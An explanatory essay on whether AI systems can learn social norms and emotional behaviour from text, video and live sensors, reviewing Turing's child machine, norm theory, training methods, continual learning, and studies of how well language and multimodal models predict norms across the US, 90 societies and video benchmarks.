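# Can an AI learn social norms and emotional behaviour from the internet, a camera and a microphone?

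## The proposal and the ideas needed to judge it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that works alongside people has to handle their social norms and emotions as well as their instructions. Developers would struggle to write these norms down as rules, because people follow far more of them than anyone has listed, and they change. One proposal is to give the system open access to the internet, a camera and a microphone while it is still in development, and let it work out from this input how people behave and what they feel.

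The system would read web pages, including news, encyclopedias, forum arguments, advice columns and etiquette guides. It would watch and listen to material made for an audience, such as political speeches, films and television series. It would also use the camera and microphone to observe ordinary life in a place such as a kitchen or an office. From this it should learn when to lower its voice, which jokes suit a wedding but not a funeral, and what an annoyed customer sounds like before complaining.

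Engineers have tried parts of this before. Robo Brain, a 2014 project, had taken in a billion images and 120,000 YouTube videos when Slashdot's *Robo Brain Project Wants To Turn the Internet Into a Robotic Hivemind* described it. Most of its lessons for robots were about objects, such as how to carry a mug by the handle, but at least one was about manners. The system could detect from people's positions that somebody was watching television, and advise a robot not to pass between that person and the screen. DARPA (2017), the research agency of the US Defense Department, made the case for such lessons, arguing that digital assistants, driverless cars and robots would have to obey the same norms as people for people to get along with them.

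### Turing's child machine

The idea goes back at least to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who asked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) why programmers should try to write an adult mind when they might write a child's and then educate it. On the last page, he suggested either starting the machine on something abstract, such as chess, or fitting it with "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English much as a child is taught, with a teacher who points at things and names them. He wanted researchers to try both.

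Turing's proposal is therefore a looser precedent than the famous phrase suggests, because his machine was to learn English, not manners. It also had a teacher, and would tend to repeat what led to a reward signal and avoid what led to a punishment signal. Turing saw that such signals carry little information. A child who could learn a poem only by guessing the words, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times, so the teacher also needs a language in which to give instructions. By contrast, a system alone with the internet and a camera has an enormous amount of material but nobody to correct it.

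*Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) recounts that Turing had already considered a version with cameras and microphones in 1948. The machine would also have had wheels and loudspeakers, and would have roamed the countryside to find things out for itself. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he remarked that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious" and dropped the plan as too slow and impracticable. In the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks revived the idea with Cog, a robot with a head, a torso, arms, television cameras, microphones and a "brain" outside its body. Many people helped train Cog, for example to reach towards objects and play with toys.

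### Social norms

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a given situation. Some norms concern grave matters such as theft and broken promises, while others concern matters such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, an example from Setman and Kelly (2020). A norm can guide conduct even if no one has written it down, which is a large part of the appeal of learning by observation.

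But the word "norm" has two meanings, which Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) insisted on separating in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do. An injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of. Their example was litter. Suppose that handbills and paper cups cover the floor of a car park, and a driver comes back to find a leaflet under the windscreen wiper. The driver can see from the floor that people here drop their leaflets, but also knows that people disapprove of littering, probably including some of those who littered. People follow descriptive norms because common behaviour is evidence of what works, and injunctive norms because they expect social reward or punishment. Cialdini and colleagues noted that the two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of.

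A camera in that car park would record the descriptive norm directly. It would detect the injunctive norm only through signs such as a frown, a notice on the wall or an overheard complaint, and on many days there would be no such signs.

Even the descriptive part takes more than counting how often people do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of tooth brushing, a morning habit that is not a social norm because people would keep it up whatever they expected of others. A norm can also apply where nobody is seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that nobody could oblige them to share their catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would conclude that the Ik had no rule about it, although the rule was why they hunted alone.

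The same entry sets out an account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri that explains both cases. On this account, people want to follow a social norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. The system therefore has to learn, in part, what people believe about other people's beliefs. Sensors do not record these beliefs, so the system would have to infer them from what people say and do.

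### Four things called emotional behaviour

"Emotional behaviour" is an even broader term. Emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels from their face, voice, words or situation. If a woman opens a letter and goes quiet, a system that infers from her face and silence that she is upset is recognising an emotion. A system that could have said beforehand that a rejection letter would upset her is predicting one, which requires no camera, only knowledge of what such letters mean and what people hope for. If the system then speaks softly and says that it is sorry, it is showing an emotion. Whether it also feels the emotion, meaning that it experiences being sorry, is a separate question.

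People's emotional behaviour often differs from what they feel. Actors show grief that they do not feel, and a good card player hides excitement. Turing wrote that his definitions of reward and punishment for the child machine "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine", and the same is true of present-day training. Researchers use the term "functional emotion" for a pattern of model behaviour that resembles that of a person under an emotion and is driven by an internal representation. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

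A system could plausibly learn to recognise, predict and show emotion from films, speeches and daily life, because these abilities involve outward signs and circumstances. A system that had watched ten thousand film funerals might display very convincing sorrow, but this would be poor evidence that it felt any, because skilled imitation would look the same.

### How a model learns

The systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions or act through software. A multimodal model also takes in images, video or sound. These models contain a very large network of simple units, and each connection between units has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. The weights start out random. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that learning is a change in these weights.

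The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of recorded material. Take the sentence "At the funeral the guests spoke in low voices". The model receives everything up to "low" and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then looks up the word that really followed and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word:

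penalty = −log p(actual next word)

If the model gave "voices" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over billions of passages. Nobody has labelled the sentence as an example of a social norm, but one way for the network to predict such sentences better is to encode something about how people behave at funerals, so norms can enter the weights as a by-product. Strictly, the training rewards knowledge of what people write about funerals, which may or may not match what they do there.

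In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples and on feedback, which gives it its role and manner. In one common method, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. These people correspond to Turing's teacher, and their preferences to his reward signal. The two stages roughly parallel the two kinds of norm, since pretraining trains the model on what is usual in the record, and post-training trains it on what the developer and the people it hired approve of. The parallel is only rough because the record also contains a lot of approval and disapproval.

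Both stages normally come before release. A user who tells a chatbot that it did well, Transformer notes, does not change its weights.

### Three set-ups that the proposal runs together

"Let it learn from the internet and a camera" could describe any of three arrangements, and they differ in what happens to the weights.

In the simplest arrangement, developers copy web pages, films and transcripts, remove what they do not want, train the model on this fixed collection, and then stop. The model never connects to the internet. The collection can also include camera footage, as files that somebody can check beforehand. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, describes a similar practice at most other providers, which train on static datasets or use paid labellers and release a new named model every few months.

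A second arrangement lets a trained model look things up. A search tool fetches a web page, or the camera supplies a picture, and the material is added to the model's context, which is all the input the model uses to produce an answer. This changes the answer without changing the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) lists several ways of adapting a system around a fixed model, including document retrieval, external memory and rewritten instructions. A household assistant could store a note that this family wants quiet during dinner and read it the next evening. That would look like learning to the family, and for many purposes it would work just as well.

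People disagree about how much an AI can learn from its context alone. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports the optimists' argument that if six months of experience in a job fit into the context, nobody needs to change the weights. But video uses up the context far faster than text does, as Patel also points out, and that is a problem for a system whose camera is always on.

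The third arrangement is continual learning, in which the model's weights change from new experience while it is in use. Of the three, it is the most like a child growing up in a household. An argument in the kitchen would change the model, which could affect how it later behaves towards people who were not there.

This would be useful because social norms change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission, which has become unacceptable. A model trained on recordings that end on a certain date can, at best, learn the norms of that date. But a continual learner has to revise the outdated belief and leave the others alone, and it can fail at either. New training can overwrite older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Or the outdated belief can survive the new evidence, which *When Does Continual Learning Require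 Learning* calls "catastrophic memorizing".

Current systems mostly combine the first two arrangements. Their developers train them on a fixed collection of data, freeze the weights, and release them with search tools and some form of stored memory. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) still treats how much a released model should adapt through its context and how much through its weights as an open research question. Patel complains that the laboratories throw away the experience their models gather in use.

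The clearest exception comes from Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces into which models divide text) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, which may have become worse in unexpected ways, and releases it if the results are good. Of the systems in the sources, this is the closest to a deployed model that learns from life, but it is still a series of frozen versions, each tested before release, and it learns from how programmers respond to code.

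Forgetting is only part of the reason for freezing a model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification. After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave and, increasingly, approval from outside bodies. All of these apply to one exact set of numbers inside the model, and once those numbers change, it is unclear what the approval covers. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust a model because what worked yesterday should work today, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users.

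An argument that holds for one arrangement often fails for another. For example, a malicious web page has to get past the developers' filters to enter a fixed collection. A model that looks things up may read the page unfiltered, but its weights don't change. With continual learning, the page could change the weights too.

### Three questions

Setman and Kelly describe humans as creatures that identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities. People tend to do all three together, but a machine might do one without the others, so the proposal needs to be judged on each separately.

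The system should be able to predict what people in a particular group would do, approve of and probably feel in a given situation. Researchers can test this by comparing its answers with people's.

A model may predict a social norm correctly but fail to follow it when nobody mentions it. For example, it may answer correctly that visitors keep their voices down near a sleeping baby, but read a recipe aloud at full volume when someone in the baby's room asks for one. A model also should not act on everything it can predict, since predicting human conduct accurately includes predicting bullying and fraud.

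Was the way the system learned safe? The question concerns the people in front of the camera, who may never have agreed to teach anyone, the system itself, which took in material from strangers with their own purposes, and everyone who deals with the system later. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the machine would do. A developer in that position can see the system behave well in many tests and still not know what else it learned.

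## Learning social norms from text

Most of the evidence on whether an AI can predict social norms comes from language models, which learn mainly from text. The evidence that they can is surprisingly strong for everyday life in the United States, but much weaker for how norms differ between societies.

### How an unwritten rule gets into text

People seldom write down the rule that one should not telephone acquaintances late at night, but they do write "Sorry to ring so late". Suppose a training collection contains many such apologies, half for late-evening calls and half for early-morning calls, and each passage mentions the hour before the apology. The model has to predict the word after "Sorry to ring so". If it ignores the hour, it can do no better than give "late" and "early" a probability of 0.5 each, and the pretraining penalty described earlier is about 0.69. If it uses the hour,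 it can give the right word a probability of, for example, 0.95, which reduces the penalty to about 0.05. Training therefore adjusts the weights so that the model uses the hour to predict which apology follows.

The model also learns from passages without an apology. Someone who rings at three in the afternoon just starts talking, so training penalises a model that predicts an apology there. Over thousands of calls, one good way to predict who will apologise is to encode roughly when a call becomes an imposition. Encoding that the limit is later for a close friend and that an emergency removes it also helps, because both change what people write next. A network that has encoded all this contains something that works much like the norm, although no sentence in the collection states it.

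A complaint shows what somebody expected and how much they minded not getting it. A letter to an advice column often describes two expectations that clash, such as a cousin's wedding and an earlier promise to a friend, and the columnist says which should come first. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl (2016) pointed out that stories can also state what characters are thinking, which nobody can observe directly. This makes text a promising source for injunctive norms. The driver in the littered car park might never frown on camera, but may well write about the litter later.

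The main weakness of learning norms from text is that writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Riedl gave the example of a news report of a bank robbery, which describes what made the robbery unusual and skips what all bank robberies have in common. Riedl thought stories could partly make up for this, because people often tell them when something unexpected happened in an ordinary situation. If a story describes a waiter chasing a diner into the street over an unpaid bill, a reader can infer that diners normally pay.

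Frequency presumably matters too. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* makes the working assumption that the more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely a model is to accept it. If so, a model learns the norms of people who write, weighted by how much they write. People also write about some behaviour far out of proportion to how often it happens.

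People may learn norms in a similar way. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model a person as something like a language model that completes patterns, in effect by answering "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" If they are right, learning social norms through prediction is less foreign to people than it sounds. But their theory starts with an adult who already knows the culture, and leaves open how people learn it. They also distinguish norms that people can state exactly, such as laws, from norms that are hard to put into words, such as how far apart to stand in conversation. Text probably teaches the second kind less well.

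### Early attempts to teach norms with stories

Before large language models, researchers tried to extract norms from stories more directly. Riedl called the aim "machine enculturation", meaning that a computer should acquire a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette. Nobody has written a complete guide to these, but every culture has fables, novels and films in which characters behave well or badly.

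Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) presented a system called Quixote. Its example was a robot that would learn to rob a pharmacy if its only goal were to fetch a prescription as fast as possible. In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested Quixote in a small simulated town with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. Quixote combined stories about buying medicine into a tree of acceptable sequences of events. An agent then learned by trial and error over 200,000 practice runs. It received a reward of 10 for each step that moved it along the tree, weighted by the share of stories that contained the event, and −1 for anything else.

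The agent learned to get examined, withdraw money, buy the drugs and go home. If both attempts to get a prescription failed, it bought the weaker drugs that needed none. Harrison and colleagues also showed people replays of this agent beside one rewarded only for bringing drugs home. In the simplest version of the task, 23 of 32 viewers found the story-trained agent more humanlike, and 2 chose the other. However, the researchers had written all 213 stories themselves and matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. The experiment showed that stories can guide an agent once somebody has done this work, but not whether a machine could do the work using stories from the internet.

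*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used existing stories. The American children's comic *Goofus & Gallant* has shown two boys in everyday situations since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each panel is already labelled as good or bad conduct. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and trained models on half of them to tell the two apart. The language model BERT classified 61% of the other half correctly without this training and 91% with it. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 82% of the time.

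Few stories label their characters this way. The National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics* summarises a later talk in which Riedl described hand-picked collections as a bottleneck and said that systems would have to learn conventions from stories on the internet. He also mentioned a suggestion to put sensors everywhere, collect video and extract common sense from it, which is very close to the proposal examined here. He considered the suggestion neither realistic nor desirable.

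### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Large language models have largely removed the labelling bottleneck, because pretraining needs no labels. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of what they pick up. The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting, belching and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus, a church and one's own room, to make 555 scenarios. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average American rating for each scenario.

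They scored the estimates in two ways. One was R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that the estimates account for. GPT-4.5 reached 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. But R² takes no notice of a constant error, and a model that put every scenario exactly two points too high would still score 1. The other measure, mean absolute error, does count this. It is the average distance between estimate and rating, whichever is higher:

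mean absolute error = (sum of |estimate − average rating|) ÷ (number of scenarios)

Over all 555 scenarios, GPT-4.5's mean absolute error was 0.68 on a ten-point scale. Its ten worst estimates included those for reading in church (2.73, against people's average of 6.43), drinking water at a job interview (7.85 against 5.39) and waving to a friend in one's own room (3.02 against 7.72). The mean absolute error for these three was about 3.6 points.

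Strimling and colleagues calculated the same figure for each participant by comparing that person's ratings with the group's averages. GPT-4.5 had a smaller error than all 555 people. Participants were at a disadvantage because they could give only whole numbers, but GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates. In a second study, also with rounded estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the average than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%. GPT-5 had the highest R² of the four models, at 0.91, which means it best captured how scenarios compared with one another, but its mean absolute error was larger than GPT-4.5's because its estimates were typically further from the actual averages.

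Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language alone can produce the ability to predict social norms. That is a little too strong, since developers also train such models on human feedback and often on images. Still, the models predicted quite precisely what Americans think of belching in a church or on a bus, without any direct experience of either place. These results don't settle whether majority approval makes conduct right.

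### Did the people and the models do the same task?

One objection to the comparison is that the models had to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who thinks reading in church is perfectly fine and rates it 9 has made no mistake, but the scoring counts this as an error of 2.57.

Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they believe the shared standard to be, so participants were estimating the norm too. This is partly convincing, since "Is it appropriate to shout in a lift?" is about more than personal taste. But people can know that others disapprove of something and still consider it acceptable, and the study could not distinguish them from people who did not know the norm. The researchers themselves suggested giving people the same task as the models.

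A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), had 320 people estimate the average rating too. The six models still did clearly better than the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though the question was about an average. The objection therefore does not account for the models' advantage, but it does justify a more modest conclusion, because outperforming the average person is a weaker result than outperforming all 555 people.

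### Why shared mistakes matter

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Strimling and colleagues correlated the models' errors, counting ratings that were too high as positive and ratings that were too low as negative. A correlation of 0 would mean that two models' errors were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. The correlations for the six pairs of models ranged from .29 to .60. All four models rated kissing at the cinema too high, perhaps because fiction often shows it but seldom shows how it affects people sitting nearby. All four rated mumbling there too low, although it disturbs others less than other ways of speaking during a film.

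Some errors were specific to certain models. The three newer models had little trouble rating waving in one's own room. GPT-5 rated reading in church slightly too high, while the other three models rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models with low ratings interpreted "reading" as private reading during the service, whereas people thought of hymns and scripture. They acknowledge that such explanations are speculative.

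Shared errors limit what one can gain by asking several models and averaging the answers. Suppose that n models make errors of the same typical size, σ, and that the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then:

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

If the errors of four models were unrelated, averaging their estimates would reduce the error from σ to half of σ. With a correlation of .49, the mean across the six pairs of models, the error falls only to about 0.79σ, and adding more such models could never bring it below 0.70σ. In the follow-up, individual people made much larger errors than the models, but their errors differed from person to person, so averaging their estimates helped dramatically, while averaging the models' estimates helped little. Groups that combined people and models did best.

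*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found something similar for social bias in models' responses to news headlines, where a simple average of several models could even make the bias worse. A developer who checks one model's grasp of norms by asking another may therefore mistake agreement for accuracy. The models' mistakes, such as a wrong answer about kissing at the cinema, also spread further than one person's would, because a few models give much the same advice to a great many people.

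### Ninety societies

These results concern one country, but in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) extended the test to 90 societies. Their benchmark was a survey of 25,422 people, which *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes in full. The survey collected ratings of 150 scenarios, made by combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate the average rating in each society.

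A model can misjudge the size of cultural differences, their pattern, or both. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and +0.4 gets the pattern right but makes the differences too small, an error that Eriksson and colleagues call compression. Estimates of +1, 0 and −1 have the right size but reverse the pattern. For each scenario, the researchers measured size by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation in the survey, and pattern by correlating the estimates with survey averages across societies. They then averaged the results across scenarios.

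| Model | Estimated spread ÷ real spread | Correlation with the real pattern | Local respondents the model beat, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | 58% |

All four models produced less than half as much variation between societies as the survey measured. Part of the measured variation is sampling noise, because some societies had few respondents, but correcting for this raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The correlations were still weak after correction, at between 0.26 and 0.40.

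The last column compares each model with people in the same society, as the American study did. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between societies. GPT-5.4 came closer to the local average than 92% of respondents in one society but only 2% in another. Comparisons between the models need some caution because GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before they answered and the other two did not. Stronger models released since then may do better.

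Within a society, the models spread their estimates across scenarios more widely than people did, so they were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. These estimates correlated at .83 to .87 with the survey. The models were good at ranking behaviours within a society but poor at estimating how societies differ. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that people in different cultures mostly agree on everyday conduct. A model with this weakness can therefore still be right about many norms, but a visitor needs help with the ones on which cultures disagree.

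#### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The models did much better on some behaviours than others. For GPT-5, the correlation with the real pattern averaged .62 for kissing on the mouth and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading the newspaper and .07 for talking. The order of accuracy was nearly the same for the other models. The researchers noticed that GPT-5 was more accurate when people who objected to a behaviour tended to call it vulgar. They registered this as a prediction before testing the other three models, and it held for all of them.

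One explanation they offer is that people write more openly about cultural differences in such matters. Travel guides warn couples about kissing in public, but hardly anyone writes about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. This fits the account above, in which a norm that nobody discusses, breaks or apologises for leaves little text to learn from. The explanation is tentative, though, because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

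#### Local languages and the unnamed society

Questions in English might not bring out what a model has learned from Arabic or Turkish text, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the average error fell by at most 0.11 points on the five-point range. Compression also eased, with the shortfall in variation shrinking by 22% to 69% depending on the model, but some of the extra variation did not match real differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were especially easy to compare because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

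When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. So a user who does not mention a country is likely to get roughly the model's estimate of American norms. However, these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies.

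#### How far to trust the benchmark

The survey did not use nationally representative samples, and about 70% of respondents were students. A model could therefore describe a country correctly and still score poorly. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5 about university students. Its average correlation with the students' real answers was .30, compared with .28 for the general question, so the mismatch explains little of the model's error. They could not determine whether the models lack knowledge of particular societies or have knowledge that the questions failed to bring out.

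Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found that people's judgments also vary within a culture, so even a model that learned the national average perfectly would miss this variation.

The models also had difficulty judging how norms change over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them what people would have said twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with two surveys of 26 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65%. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. Much of what the models got right concerned changing attitudes to listening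 to music on headphones, which many people have written about.

### Predicting how people react when someone breaks a norm

Knowing a norm includes knowing how people react when somebody breaks it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 violations based on situations from the discussion site Reddit, such as a colleague taking credit for another person's work. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account of social norms appeared earlier, co-wrote the paper. The researchers asked 871 people in the United States how family and close friends, more distant acquaintances, and strangers would react and ought to react to these violations, and put the same questions to six models.

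People expected restraint, and more of it as social distance increased. "Do nothing" made up 22% of their answers for family and close friends, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. Across the same three groups, direct confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8%. The models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation. They were least accurate about strangers, although several shifted towards inaction there. When asked what observers should do, the models chose gossip less and confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint.

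Models also underestimated how often people feel ashamed or guilty when a close relative or friend behaves badly. These two emotions made up about 19% of the answers for observers close to the person, while the models' estimates ranged from 4% to 11%. If someone asks a chatbot how their family will react to a missed birthday, the reply may therefore overstate anger and understate shared embarrassment.

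The results from 90 societies support this, since all four models rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than people did. Rai and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more outrage than daily life does, or that post-training rewards firm moral judgments. They tested only post-trained models, so they could not tell which. Their human benchmark also consists of expectations, and people tend to overestimate how readily others punish, so real reactions may be milder and the models further off than the study suggests.

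The models were better at predicting what observers would do than what people thought observers should do. This counts slightly against the idea that text is a good source for injunctive norms. But the American ratings were also about approval, and models predicted those very well. Predicting what observers should do may be harder because it depends on who, if anyone, is entitled to object, as well as on whether the act is wrong.

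All of these studies used questions about a named behaviour. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) instead gave models descriptions of scenes in which they had to take account of unstated social norms. The models could follow the norms when the researchers listed them in the prompt, but did not reliably supply them on their own.

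## Learning social conduct from film, television and video

Film, television and video record much that writers leave out, such as how close people stand, where they look and how long they wait before answering. Current multimodal models identify most of these cues when asked about them. They are much worse at judging when to intervene and at following a norm that nobody has mentioned.

### Six hundred hours of television

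The clearest early test is *Anticipating Visual Representations from Unlabeled Video* (Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba, 2015). The researchers, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), trained a neural network on more than 600 hours of television from YouTube. The shows included *The Office* and *Desperate Housewives*, according to MIT News' *Teaching machines to predict the future*. The network then had to predict, from a single frame of two people, whether they would hug, kiss, shake hands or high-five one second later.

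Like the pretraining of a language model, this training needed no labels. The network received one frame and predicted a representation of the frame a second later, because predicting every pixel would have been very hard. The representation is a list of numbers that an existing image-recognition network computes from a picture. It reflects the picture's contents, such as a face, more than its exact colours. Training reduced the squared distance between the predicted numbers and those computed from the actual later frame.

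A squared penalty causes trouble when the future is open. Suppose that couples who stand in a certain way kiss half the time and hug half the time, and that one number in the representation is +1 for a kiss and −1 for a hug. If the network predicts g, its average penalty is:

½(g − 1)² + ½(g + 1)² = g² + 1

The penalty is smallest at g = 0, which is neither a kiss nor a hug. Vondrick and colleagues therefore trained three partly shared networks and, for each frame, corrected the one whose prediction was closest. This allowed one network to specialise in kisses and another in hugs. A classifier trained on a small set of labelled clips named the action in each prediction, and the system combined the three results.

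The system was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the best of the simpler methods and 25% for guessing. The average person scored 71.7%, and a majority vote among 12 volunteers scored 85.8%. In one clip, the system predicted a hug, but a third person walked in and prevented it.

The system probably didn't learn much about manners. When the researchers replaced the television shows with 400 hours of mostly sports and tutorials, the system did just as well, at 43.6%. It had probably learned how bodies move before they touch, which a wrestling match also shows. The test also covered only what people would do next, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the system could tell a welcome hug from an unwelcome one.

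Six hundred hours of video is also very little. CBS News' *How do you teach human interaction to robots?* compared it with the nearly 60,000 hours a child has spent awake by age ten. Vondrick told MIT News that he was curious how much better the algorithms would get with a lifetime's worth of video.

### What replaced this method

Later models have been trained on at least that much video. Developers now mostly use general multimodal models and ask them about a clip in ordinary words, instead of building a separate predictor for each kind of action. The same model can answer questions about handshakes and queues, and can apply what it learned from text to what it sees. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 such models. Some were general systems such as Gemini and GPT, and others were built for robots, continuous video or sound.

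Even these models often receive much less than the full recording. In AIRIS, models that could not process sound received a transcript of the speech. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave models video and sound where possible, and otherwise a transcript and at most 64 still frames, taken one per second. A half-second glance can fall between two frames, and a transcript removes the tone of voice. However, Zhou and colleagues found no significant overall advantage for models designed for continuous video or raw sound.

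### What video adds to text

Suppose a story contains the line "Of course you can stay," she said. A film of the same moment might also show her pausing for two seconds, glancing at the clock, answering in a flat voice and staying in the doorway. Most viewers would conclude that the guest should leave. A novelist could describe all this but would usually pick one or two details, and people who write about their own day rarely mention any. *Where Norms and References Collide* suggests that a shortage of texts about such everyday physical situations may be one reason language models handle them badly.

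Hu and colleagues measured how much pictures help a model answer questions about social episodes. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions about 630 recorded episodes. They tested one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with different parts of the material. It scored 64.0% with the question alone, 67.0% with a transcript of the speech added, 73.4% with the pictures but no speech, and 76.5% with everything. The pictures alone therefore raised the score about three times as much as the transcript alone. Scores on this benchmark should be read with caution, because the model got well over half the marks from the wording of the questions.

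### Weighing norms against each other

A model can interpret a scene correctly and still choose an inappropriate action. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 questions about first-person video clips. Each question offered five possible next actions, and the model had to choose the most appropriate one and the best reason for it. Several actions were often plausible because norms conflicted. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The correct answer is to get to dry ground first.

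People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and several generations have followed. The researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without the video, and people had checked every answer. Both steps probably widened the gap between people and models.

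Rezaei and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 100 questions and found that over 70% of errors came from faulty reasoning about norms, such as prioritizing the wrong one. Fewer than 25% came from misperceiving the scene.

*EgoGapBench* (2026) reused 543 of the questions and found another weakness. When it added an option that copied an action visible in the clip, models often chose that option and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action had no such effect. This matters for a system meant to learn by watching. If a video shows a host carving a turkey, a guest should perhaps hold out a plate, but a model with this weakness might copy the host and reach for a knife.

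### Three-second clips

Perception was a bigger problem in a Johns Hopkins University study, *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025). The study used 250 three-second clips of people doing everyday things. At least ten people had rated each clip, and they largely agreed on questions such as how close together the people in it were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating and how pleasant the scene was.

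The researchers then tested more than 350 models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it processed the clips, rather than asking it questions, and used 200 clips to fit a simple linear formula that predicted the human ratings from this activity. They tested the formula on the other 50 clips. If it predicted those ratings well, the model's internal representation contained the social information in a form that was easy to extract.

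Image models did best on the spatial ratings, such as distance and whether people faced each other. On every rating of actions, social interaction or mood, the best model was a language model that received only human-written captions of the clips. Most of these models still fell short of the agreement among the raters. Video models were no better than image models on most ratings, although they did better on communication and mood.

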